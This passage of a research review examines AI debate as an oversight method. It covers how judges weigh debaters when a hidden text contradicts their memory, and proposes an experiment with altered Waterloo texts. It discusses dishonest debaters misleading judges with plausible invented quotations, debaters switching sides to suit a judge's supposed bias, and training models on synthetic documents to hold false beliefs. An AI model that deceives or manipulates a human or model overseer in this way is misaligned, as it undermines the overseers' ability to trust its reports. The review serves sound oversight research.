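These models are several generations old, so the comparisons are more likely to hold up than the percentages. One comparison tests whether rebuttal helps. Arnesen and colleagues tried a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's. Accuracy reached 75%, almost as high as with debate, and debates with one turn did as well as those with two. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo judged no better with extra rounds, and GPT-3.5 judged worse after the second.

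Rebuttal may matter more when the judge already remembers an answer. If the debater arguing for Napoleon leaves even a slight doubt about the surrender scene unanswered, the judge can go back to the answer it remembers, Wellington. None of these experiments tested a judge that had such a memory.

### Intuition without a prior

Judges who start at even odds can still bring mistaken beliefs to a debate. Michael and colleagues read the human debates that judges got wrong and tagged the causes, allowing several tags per debate. They tagged 29% as "misled by intuition", meaning that the dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition. Khan and colleagues used the same label when a judge relied on incorrect intuition or priors, and applied it to 5% of wrong debate verdicts. Both figures are for human judges.

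These percentages come from small counts, about seven debates out of 24 in the first study and three out of 57 in the second. The two groups also defined the label differently, and each tagged its own debates. But the difference could be real, because the debaters were people in the first study and GPT-4-Turbo in the second. Experienced human debaters may be better than the model at noticing what a judge is inclined to believe and building a case on it. If so, the problem could grow as model debaters improve.

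A judge can assign equal probability to both answers about the family and still have firm ideas about why families travel, or about how science fiction stories usually end. These intuitions affect how strong a quotation seems. In the Bayesian model, they distort the likelihood ratio but not the prior, so recording the judge's belief before the debate would not detect them.

More often, the judge erred because the debater with the correct answer used evidence poorly. This caused 67% of wrong debate verdicts in the study by Khan and colleagues and 46% in the one by Michael and colleagues. A study of conflicts between memory and text would have to separate these cases from the ones where the judge saw the decisive passage and rejected it.

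### Trusting the text too little or too much

Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments from debates to test what each contributes. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with both, and highest with quotations alone. Arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that quote verification, rather than argument, accounts for most of the judge's accuracy on QuALITY.

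This should help the debater defending the text-correct answer when memory and text conflict, since that debater has the best quotations. But the judges in this test had no memory that conflicted with the text. If limited to quotations, the debater arguing for Wellington could not suggest that the surrender was a dream, but the judge might still think of it.

The same judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, even though they were instructed not to. This is the opposite of ignoring a genuine quotation, but both errors can favour the remembered answer. Wellington's debater could invent a scene in which the Prussians arrive in time, and the judge might accept it because it matches what the judge already believes. The relevant test would be whether judges were more likely to believe unverified quotations that seemed plausible, but Khan and colleagues don't report this.

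Verification can also reject genuine text. In one of Kenton and colleagues' sample debates, the software marked a passage as unverified after the debater shortened it with an ellipsis. A judge that follows its instructions would then disregard real evidence.

Kenton and colleagues were surprised to find that asking judges to reason step by step before voting made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that weaker judges that reason for themselves disregard better reasoning from the debaters. Similarly, GPT-4o reasoned about implausible reference answers and overrode them. In both cases, the explanation for the lower scores is only a hypothesis.

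### Have the judges read the stories?

Human judges had probably never read these stories, but Michael and colleagues warned in a footnote that GPT-4's training data probably included them, since they are in the public domain. This did not affect their own results, because GPT-4 was only a debater and had the full text. But they noted that it could be a problem for later work with model judges, because it would be hard to guarantee that a judge was relying on the debate and not on its knowledge of the story.

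The later studies dealt with this in different ways:

- Khan and colleagues used the no-text baseline as a check. If a judge remembered the stories, it should beat 50% without any help, and it scored 48%.
- Arnesen and colleagues removed test questions about any story that appeared in the debates they had used for training. This prevents the judge from learning a story during that extra training, but not from having learned it earlier.
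- Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, state that hiding the story prevents the judge from relying on background knowledge. Hiding a text removes it from the prompt, but it can't remove what the judge learned in training.

The no-text baseline is a sensible but incomplete check, because it shows the judge only the question and two answers, whereas a debate also includes several sentences from the story. An exact quotation may be a much better cue for recalling a text than a question about it. A stricter baseline would add quotations from the story that are irrelevant to the question. If these raised accuracy, the judge would probably be recognising the story.

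This kind of contamination makes debate look better than it is, because a judge that remembers the original story also remembers the answer the text supports. Its memory therefore agrees with the quotations, and the two can conflict only if someone changes the story.

### What a score of 48% leaves open

A baseline near 50% also doesn't show that the judge has no priors. A judge that sees only the questions would score 50% if it thought both answers equally likely and guessed, but it would score the same if it were 90% sure of one answer to every question and wrong half the time.

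The two judges would behave differently in a debate. Suppose the quotations favour the text-correct answer with a likelihood ratio of 5. The first judge's probability for that answer rises to 83%, and it gets every question right. The second judge still gets half of them wrong, because on those questions its probability for the text-correct answer rises only from 10% to 36%. An experimenter who knew only the baseline would probably attribute the second judge's errors to the debaters.

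The probabilities that these two judges assign can distinguish them. Under Michael and colleagues' logarithmic scoring rule, without the penalty for extra rounds, the first judge averages −1 and the second −1.74. The priors recorded for their human judges rule out the second pattern. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was consistently overconfident after debates and consultancies, but they report only accuracy for their no-text result.

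The choice of questions makes a misleading baseline more likely. The wrong options were chosen to be tempting, and the questions are ones that hurried readers got wrong. When a judge without the text doesn't remember the answer, it may therefore choose the wrong one more than half the time, which can hide its knowledge of the stories. If a judge remembered a fifth of the answers and chose the wrong option on 60% of the rest, it would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

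Reedi and colleagues paired the correct answer with whichever option came next in the dataset rather than with the best distractor. This should make the wrong answers less tempting on average, but their main comparison, between two ways of optimising debaters, doesn't include a no-text score.

A judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored 92.5% with the full story, so it can't have kept a wrong belief after reading it on more than 7.5% of the questions. Weaker wrong beliefs could have been more common, because a judge might give one up after reading the whole story but keep it after reading a few quotations. Most of the model judges' priors about obscure science fiction were probably weak. The baseline is consistent with that but can't establish it.

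### When the judge already knows the subject

One of Kenton and colleagues' three hidden-text tasks is BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, such as whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The researchers note in their appendix that language models probably know much more about these questions than about QuALITY's, so extracting passages matters less. In their summary of the tasks, they describe the article as necessary for QuALITY but possibly unnecessary for BoolQ.

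| | QuALITY | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Little-known science fiction | Wikipedia article |
| Can the judge answer from memory? | Rarely, if it doesn't know the story | Often |
| What a correct verdict after a debate shows | Probably that the debate helped | That the judge used the debate, its memory or both |
| What editing the text would do | Give the judge a new story it has no view on | Often create a knowledge conflict |

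A judge that ignored every quotation could do well on BoolQ, because the article usually matches what the judge remembers. High accuracy on BoolQ therefore doesn't show that the judge would follow an article that contradicted its memory. Kenton and colleagues say that BoolQ showed many of the same overall patterns as QuALITY, but their main results combine the three hidden-text tasks.

Tasks with no hidden text show more about how a knowledgeable judge uses a debate. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself on such tasks, it was less accurate than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-4, where debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. They suggest that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the transcript and use its own expertise. But a judge that did only that would score the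 same with or without a debate, so the lower scores suggest that the judge sometimes abandoned a correct answer because of the debaters' arguments.

The exception among the ten benchmarks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A judge's memory is most likely to be wrong on such questions, so debate may have helped by exposing false beliefs. That would be encouraging, but it is only one benchmark, and the debaters had no source to quote.

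Kenton and colleagues also read 12 TruthfulQA debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited that. The other six involved poor debating, inattention, faulty logic or a claim that nobody could check. The researchers don't list a false belief held by the judge as a cause, but such a belief is hard to see in a transcript, since a judge that already accepts a misconception may describe the argument for it as stronger.

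More recent work, such as Carro and colleagues', has moved away from hidden texts. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. In their own proposer-and-critic experiments on programming and logic puzzles, debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and checked less.

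Of the three judges that benefited from debate, two had leaned toward accepting solutions and mainly became better at rejecting wrong ones. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, had leaned toward rejecting solutions and mainly became better at accepting correct ones. So debate can correct a judge's initial leaning in either direction, at least when the judge can check the claims for itself. Such a leaning is not the same as remembering a particular answer, though, and the judge in a hidden-text debate can check much less.

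### The missing experiment

No published debate experiment appears to have altered a hidden text so that it contradicts what the judge remembers. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024), models defend preset answers, including ones they would not have given, and a judge then decides which is more factual. "Counterfactual" here describes the positions the models defend, and the method does not alter a source text.

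The missing experiment would run a hidden-text debate on altered passages like those in the question-answering studies. The judge must know the subject well, so Waterloo or a BoolQ article would suit the experiment better than obscure science fiction. Each question would have three versions of the text.

| Text | Text-correct answer | Verdict if the judge follows the text | Verdict if the judge follows memory |
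|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Wellington wins at Waterloo | Wellington | Wellington | Wellington |
| Altered: Napoleon wins at Waterloo | Napoleon | Napoleon | Wellington |
| Invented names: the altered text with the battle and both generals renamed | The general in Napoleon's place | The general in Napoleon's place | No preference |

The altered text should be a coherent rewrite, because models often reject passages where only a name has been swapped. The invented-name version should differ from it only in the names and in any other details, such as dates and places, that would identify the battle. The experiment could then proceed as follows.

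1. Record the judge's beliefs before the debate, in a separate conversation, so that it can't see its earlier answer and feel bound by it. Ask both who won the real battle and who probably wins in this text, since the second is the relevant prior. Ask with the options in both orders. Khan and colleagues found cases where a judge reversed its verdict when the options changed places and was still more than 98% confident.
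2. Hold the debates with verified quotes, and ask who won "according to the text". Run each debate again with the two models on opposite sides, and have the judge read each transcript in both orders.
3. Test the same judge with no text, with the whole text, and with only the decisive passage and no arguments.
4. Separate the verdicts in which the judge's prior favoured the text-correct answer from those in which it favoured the other one. Also note whether the decisive passage appeared in the debate.

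The main result would be the cost of memory:

cost of memory = accuracy with invented names − accuracy with the altered text

If a judge got 80% right with invented names and 60% with the altered text, memory would have lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Comparing this with the drop when the judge reads only the decisive passage would show what the debate contributed. A drop of 5 points there would mean that the arguments for Wellington made the conflict worse, while a drop of 30 would mean that the debate helped the judge to overcome its memory.

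The debaters' own memories complicate this comparison. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. A model assigned to Napoleon might argue badly because it too remembers Wellington's victory, and the judge could then choose Wellington because his side argued better. Swapping the models' sides doesn't solve this if both remember that Wellington won. Khan and colleagues also found that debaters sometimes concede when assigned an answer they think is false, so the experimenters would need to count concessions on each side.

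One solution is to reuse transcripts. The experimenters could hold a debate over the text with invented names, show the transcript to one copy of the judge, then restore the real names and show it to a second copy. Both copies would read the same arguments, but only the second would remember the battle, so any consistent difference in their verdicts would come from the judge. These transcripts would contain no appeals to history, because the debaters would not know which battle they were discussing. Comparing them with debates over the altered text would show how much such appeals add.

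A debate verdict normally has no "Uncertain" option, so a judge that hesitates looks the same as one that firmly rejects the text. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) compares the designs of earlier conflict experiments, one of which offered that option alongside the remembered answer and the answer in the text. Recording the judge's final probability would distinguish hesitation from firm rejection without changing the procedure.

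The experiment would not have to be unusually large. It would need about 290 questions for each version of the text to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%, treating the versions as independent samples. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, which would be too few on that basis, but Khan and colleagues used 400 in their larger comparison. Because each question appears in every version, a paired analysis could probably use fewer. It would be harder to find several hundred facts that the judge remembers firmly and that a writer can reverse without making the text absurd.

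## Debates in which the judge's belief is measured first

Several debate experiments record what the judge believes before the debate starts. These debates are about claims that are true or false in the world, not about what a particular text says. The judge chooses an answer and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, then reads the debate and answers the same question again.

Two rates describe the effect of such a debate. The correction rate, c, is the share of judges who began wrong and switched to the right answer. The loss rate, m, is the share who began right and switched to the wrong one. If a is the accuracy before the debate,

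accuracy after = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a debate corrects 40% of the judges who start out wrong (c) and misleads 10% of those who start out right (m). A group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 65%, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 85%. Accuracy stays the same when the starting accuracy is c / (c + m), which is 80% here. The same debate can therefore look helpful with one group of judges and harmful with another, even if it affects individual judges in the same way.

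### Human judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and nuclear fusion. In each pair, one statement was true and the other was a false statement that followed from a broader false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to accept the false statement that the United States only funded exploratory research in the 1970s, and to reject the true statement that it banned supersonic passenger flights.

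The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and kept the numbers holding true and false broad beliefs roughly equal. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no information about what the judge believed, but each had to argue from the broad belief behind its own statement.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. They selected 121 claims and recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing both reliable web pages and misinformation, and the judge could question both copies.

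Both studies compared debate with consultancy. The table converts their published percentages into correction and loss rates.

| Study and procedure | Judgements | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correction rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate before a group discussion | 127 | 52% | 63% | 34% | 11% |
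| Carro and colleagues, debate before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 35% | 26% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61% | 60% | 46% | 31% |

Debate beat consultancy in both studies because fewer judges abandoned right answers, but it did not lead more judges to correct wrong ones. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in conflicts between memory and text, where the judge usually begins with the wrong answer.

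The consultancy results show why the correction rates are so similar. Among judges who began wrong, 75% switched when Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for the truth, 19% when it argued for the judge's own mistake, and 45% after a debate. Adding a defender of the false answer to the case for the truth therefore makes judges less likely to change their minds.

The main result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a statistically significant rise in judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, after they read a debate. The 16-point gain may be an overestimate, because two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before discussing their verdicts, gained only 11 and 4 percentage points from reading it, and neither gain is significant. The first group also began below 50%, so guessing again would have raised their accuracy, but the judges kept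 89% of their right answers, which they would not have done by guessing.

Broad false beliefs were hard to overcome. Among the judges in the first group who held such a belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Among those with a true broad belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

Rahman and colleagues' sceptics tell us less about false beliefs than their label suggests, because they began with 62% accuracy on the specific claims, compared with 64% for the mainstream group. Both groups gained 7 points from debate. The abstract's figure of +15.2% for mainstream judges is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. The researchers also chose the debate judges from people who had already done consultancies, selecting them for thoughtful engagement. These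 judges started only slightly more accurate, but they may have been better at using arguments.

In Rahman and colleagues' debates, less confident people changed their minds more readily. Judges who began wrong with confidence below 40 switched 62% of the time, compared with 33% of those with confidence above 70. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction, although the two groups may also have judged claims on different subjects. Carro and colleagues found slightly larger gains among less confident people, but the difference was not significant.

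### Model judges with beliefs of their own

Carro and colleagues also tested eight models as judges. The table gives the results for the five commercial models when the researchers did not assign them a belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correction rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% (13 of 30) | 1% (2 of 168) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) |
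| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% (10 of 16) | 6% (11 of 180) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% (8 of 27) | 6% (11 of 171) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% (5 of 28) | 10% (17 of 162) |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant (p = .044), though Claude Sonnet 4's loss came close (p = .068). Each model read every debate in both orders, so the 28 cases in which Claude started with a wrong belief probably involve only about 14 different claims, and the correction rates are rough estimates.

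Even so, they complicate the claim in the paper's title. Taken together, the five models corrected 37% of their wrong answers, about the same as the human judges, and lost only 5% of their right ones. At those rates, the gains and losses cancel out when starting accuracy is 89%, and the models started at 88% on average. Debate therefore had almost no room to improve their overall accuracy. Carro and colleagues similarly note that the models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which left them little to gain.

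The contrast between people and models is largely a difference in starting accuracy, at least for these five models. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which corrected few errors and switched away from more right answers than any of the others.

Three small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 74% to 63% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 68% to 59%, though only Gemma's drop was significant. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. A model that favours whichever side it reads first will lose accuracy in a debate regardless of what it remembers, so these drops are poor evidence about memory.

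### Beliefs assigned by prompt

The commercial models made few mistakes of their own, so Carro and colleagues created more by assigning them beliefs. They put a broad belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and told the judge to respond from that perspective. Each model judged the debates once with a true belief and once with a false one.

The assigned belief usually determined the model's first answer, but not always. The table combines the five commercial models.

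| Assigned belief | Answer before the debate | Judgements | Switched after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | 918 | 1% |
| True | Wrong | 72 | 83% |
| False | Right | 113 | 81% |
| False | Wrong | 877 | 13% |

Judges whose first answer conflicted with their assigned belief nearly always switched to the answer that matched it. The debaters probably helped them switch, because each argued from one of the broad beliefs and so made clear which statement went with that belief.

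Whether the assigned belief was true also had some effect. Judges abandoned an answer that matched their assigned belief 13% of the time if the belief was false, but only 1% of the time if it was true. The rate for false beliefs ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 26% for GPT-4o. Either the debater on the true side argued better or the judge's training knowledge made that side's arguments more convincing, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

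Claude Sonnet 4 switched answers more often in consultancies, where it heard only one side, than in debates. When assigned a false belief, it switched from the wrong answer to the right one in 20% of consultancies and 8% of debates. When assigned a true belief, it switched from right to wrong in 22% of consultancies and 4% of debates. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when models read passages supporting one side or both.

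When these judges refused to switch positions, they may also have been following instructions rather than acting on conviction. Their final prompt told them to take their earlier belief into account, to judge only from that belief and the arguments, and to set aside general knowledge. It allowed them to switch if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might find these instructions contradictory.

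The final prompt also repeated the judge's first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A debate includes both support and contradiction, so it is unclear which tendency would be stronger. Asking for the first answer in a separate conversation would keep it from influencing the final one.

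Rahman and colleagues assigned GPT-4o more detailed personas. Each copied one participant's age, education, politics and other traits, along with their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

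It is unclear why personas helped. GPT-4o's verdicts after a debate agreed with the participants' 66% of the time with personas and 68% without, so personas did not make its verdicts more like theirs. The personas may have supplied some useful facts. The researchers matched claims to the survey questions, and one claim and one question were both about whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment. Including the answer to that question would help a mainstream persona but hurt a sceptical one, so this is at best a partial explanation.

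In further tests with climate claims and no human judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B became much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was steadier in debates. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80%.

### Prompted beliefs and trained beliefs

A belief assigned by prompt is part of the context, not parametric knowledge. When a prompt tells GPT-5.2 that supersonic aircraft do not exist, its training still supports the opposite. The judges assigned false beliefs therefore faced a knowledge conflict in which the context was false and their memory was right, the reverse of the Waterloo novel. Their reluctance to switch shows how strongly they followed the prompt, not how strongly they would hold on to something they had learned in training.

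*Believe It or Not* (2025) compares false beliefs that models learn in training with false beliefs they are given in a prompt. Researchers trained models on synthetic documents, such as articles written as if a false fact were true. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then argued over four turns that the fact was false, pointing out contradictions. The trained models kept the false belief, while models that had only received it in a prompt often gave it up. Training worked less well for the most obviously false facts.

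*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method between stating a false fact in the prompt and training the model on that fact directly. The researchers trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each fact, with the fact stated in the prompt, so that it would learn to believe what its prompt said. They compared it with 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The method worked better than an ordinary prompt, but repeated challenges still overturned the resulting beliefs more easily than beliefs trained in directly.

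These results suggest that debates might correct trained beliefs less often than prompted ones, which Carro and colleagues' judges corrected 13% of the time. The comparison is loose because the challenger in these tests had no opponent and the models were not told to judge from an assigned perspective.

Changing a model's internal activity is another way to assign a belief. Carro and colleagues tried this on the three open models with persona capping, which keeps the activity in some layers close to the pattern of a chosen persona, such as a physicist or a person with a fear of flying. Persona capping worked poorly on its own, with the models' first answers matching the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% for methods that also stated the belief in the prompt.

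The case that matters most for oversight is the one in which the judge is wrong and the source is right. Experimenters could test it by training a judge on synthetic documents to believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, then holding a hidden-text debate over an accurate history book. They would need to check that the judge expresses the belief when answering ordinary questions as well as questions phrased like the training documents. None of the debate experiments described here does this.

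### Panels of judges

If individual judges make different mistakes, a vote should correct some of them. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of groups of three human participants who had read the same debate. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. Both gains were significant. Group discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after, but participants became more confident.

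Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less. The researchers split the judges' beliefs by a margin of one, so a panel of three had either two judges with the true belief or two with the false one. When the majority had the true belief, the panel's vote was right 89% of the time before the debate and 95% after it. When the majority had the false belief, accuracy stayed at 12%. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three, and neither kind of vote produced a significant gain.

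Discussion made these judges conform. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the judges had to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer somewhat more often than a wrong one, but the difference was not significant.

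Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but slightly lowered it on panels of identical judges. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

Panels of identical judges are the closer comparison for a conflict between memory and text. Every copy of a judge remembers that Wellington won at Waterloo, and so would almost any other model, so adding judges would mostly add votes for Wellington. Voudouris and colleagues predict that a majority vote will preserve this kind of shared error.

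Confidence also does not reliably identify the judges who are right. When people in Carro and colleagues' study were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The model judges on panels were 10 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that did not, but only 3.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. When the assigned belief was false, they were less confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones.

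### Debaters who believe the other side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debaters' beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently.

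Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a debater as a person likely to disagree with the debater's view, then let the debater choose a side. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely did so when given no description of the judge. Kovařík and Carey's analysis predicts this switching for debaters who are free to choose their answer.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the persona and was told to stay objective. The experiment therefore tests only how debaters respond to a supposed bias. It doesn't show how a biased judge would respond to a debate, and it can't measure accuracy because there are no right answers.

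All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments from the same model, it rated the ones arguing against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Winning a debate may also depend on qualities GPT-5 didn't rate, such as consistency across rounds.

The judge also chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, even though the debaters changed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* takes this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but one side of a moral dilemma may also be easier to defend. The researchers could have tested the paper's explanation by recording the judge's opinion beforehand, but they did not.

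### Judges that stop checking

A judge that changes its mind may have found a good reason or may only be deferring to the last speaker. Elasky and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by reading judges' written reasoning on programming and logic problems. They sampled correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the solution itself.

| Judge | After the solver's opening only | After a full consultancy | After the solver's and critic's openings | After a full debate |
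|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first two judges gained nothing from debate, and their checking fell sharply once a critic had spoken. Reduced checking may not be the only reason, because neither had a critic better than itself. The sample is small, with about 20 transcripts for each kind of outcome on the programming problems, and a judge can check an answer without writing down the steps.

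The result helps to explain why similar debates can affect model judges so differently, but checking would not always help a judge that remembers the wrong answer. A judge can't check who wins in a hidden novel by working through an example, as it can with a program. It has to check the claim that Napoleon won against the verified quotes. If it uses what it knows about 1815 instead, careful checking will lead it to reject the right answer.

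### From true claims to altered texts

In all the factual debates above, the right answer was the one that was actually true, so a model's memory usually helped it. A judge that ignored both debaters and answered from memory would have scored about 88%. The same judge would score close to zero if the debate were about a text altered to contradict its memory.

The correction rate is the figure most relevant to altered texts. If the five commercial judges began with only 5% of their answers right and kept their correction rate of 37% and loss rate of 5%, debate would raise their accuracy to about 40%, and most of their verdicts would still be wrong.

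The rate could be higher in a hidden-text debate, because the debater with the text-correct answer can quote a passage that settles the question. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues gave the judge quotations that software had verified. The rate could also be lower, because a judge is likely to be surer of what it remembers about Waterloo than the models were of their wrong answers. Those answers were about unfamiliar details, such as the military uses of 3D bioprinting, and were probably guesses in many cases. The human judges who were surest of a wrong answer were the hardest to correct.

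The low loss rates apply less well to altered texts. They show that debate helps judges who start with the right answer keep it, which is valuable when memory is reliable. With an altered text, the judge usually starts with the wrong answer, and the debater defending it may be just as effective at helping the judge keep it. The results for assigned beliefs suggest this, since Claude Sonnet 4 gave up a false belief less often in debates than in consultancies. But human judges corrected their mistakes about equally often in both, so this may be a weakness of particular judges rather than of debate itself.

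## Attempts to make models follow the text

Researchers have tried to make models follow a text instead of their memory by switching off parts of the network, changing the training data, adjusting the scores of candidate answers and rewording the prompt. If the answers change, the model's reliance on memory can be altered. If the researchers altered only one part of the network, the change also suggests that this part helps cause the behaviour, although different alterations often have similar effects. Nearly all of these experiments use question answering, so applying their results to a debate judge requires some extrapolation.

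### Inside the network

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from a name in an early sentence to the point where the model is about to answer. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately and can add facts the model stored in training. In the Waterloo case, feed-forward networks might add "Wellington" to the model's representation of the word "Waterloo", while an attention head brings in "Napoleon" from the surrender scene.

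Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied this conflict in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital of France. In the middle and later layers, some attention heads, which they call memory heads, mainly brought the remembered answer to the end of the prompt, while others, which they call context heads, mainly brought the answer in the text. When they switched off the heads that made the text's answer less likely, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over eight models. When they switched off the heads that made the remembered answer less likely, the share of remembered answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%.

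This is good evidence that the heads affect the answer, but pruning them was not always better than simply telling the model to follow the text. GPT-2 XL followed the text on 88% of the questions about capitals when the prompt told it to, and on 69% after pruning. Pruning had a clearer advantage with longer texts. When the false statement took the form of a short document, Llama2-7B followed it only 4% of the time. An instruction didn't help, but pruning raised the rate to 73%. Jin and colleagues did not study what other abilities the model loses when these heads are pruned.

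Pruning memory heads might also not be enough in a debate. When the prompt contained one sentence supporting the remembered capital and another contradicting it, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. It copied that answer from the supporting sentence instead of retrieving it from what it had learned about the country. A debate judge could likewise copy "Wellington" from the transcript, where one debater has written it many times. The supporting sentence came first in the researchers' example prompt, so order may explain part of the preference.

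Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads do not divide consistently into memory heads and context heads, because the same head can favour memory in one prompt and the text in another. In Gemma-2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the text's answer when the text was a single false sentence. When the text was a coherent false paragraph, removing two of those heads lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 for one and 0.13 for the other.

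Removing several heads together can also undo some of the benefit. In a test that aimed to restore the remembered answer, switching off the three heads that were most helpful to remove raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore designed a method called JuICE, which uses only heads that shift the answer in the wanted direction for every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again with scaled copies of them added.

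JuICE raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 43% to 67% on five datasets where the right answer was the one the prompt called for, compared with 56% for pruning. The largest gain was in completing well-known proverbs with an unexpected word. The dataset most similar to a debate over an altered text consists of passages with swapped names. JuICE raised the score on that dataset from 19% to 35%, while a plain instruction raised it to 33%.

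Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, asked Llama 3 8B a set of questions several times each and kept those on which its most common answer contradicted an accurate document. Some feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the network were more active when the model's answers contradicted the document. The researchers switched off eight of these layers and trained the model further to prefer the document. Averaged over six datasets, the share of answers that matched the document rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share that matched memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%.

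| Version of the model | Matches the document | Matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers switched off, no extra training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Extra training, all layers on | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both changes | 69.5% | 6.2% |
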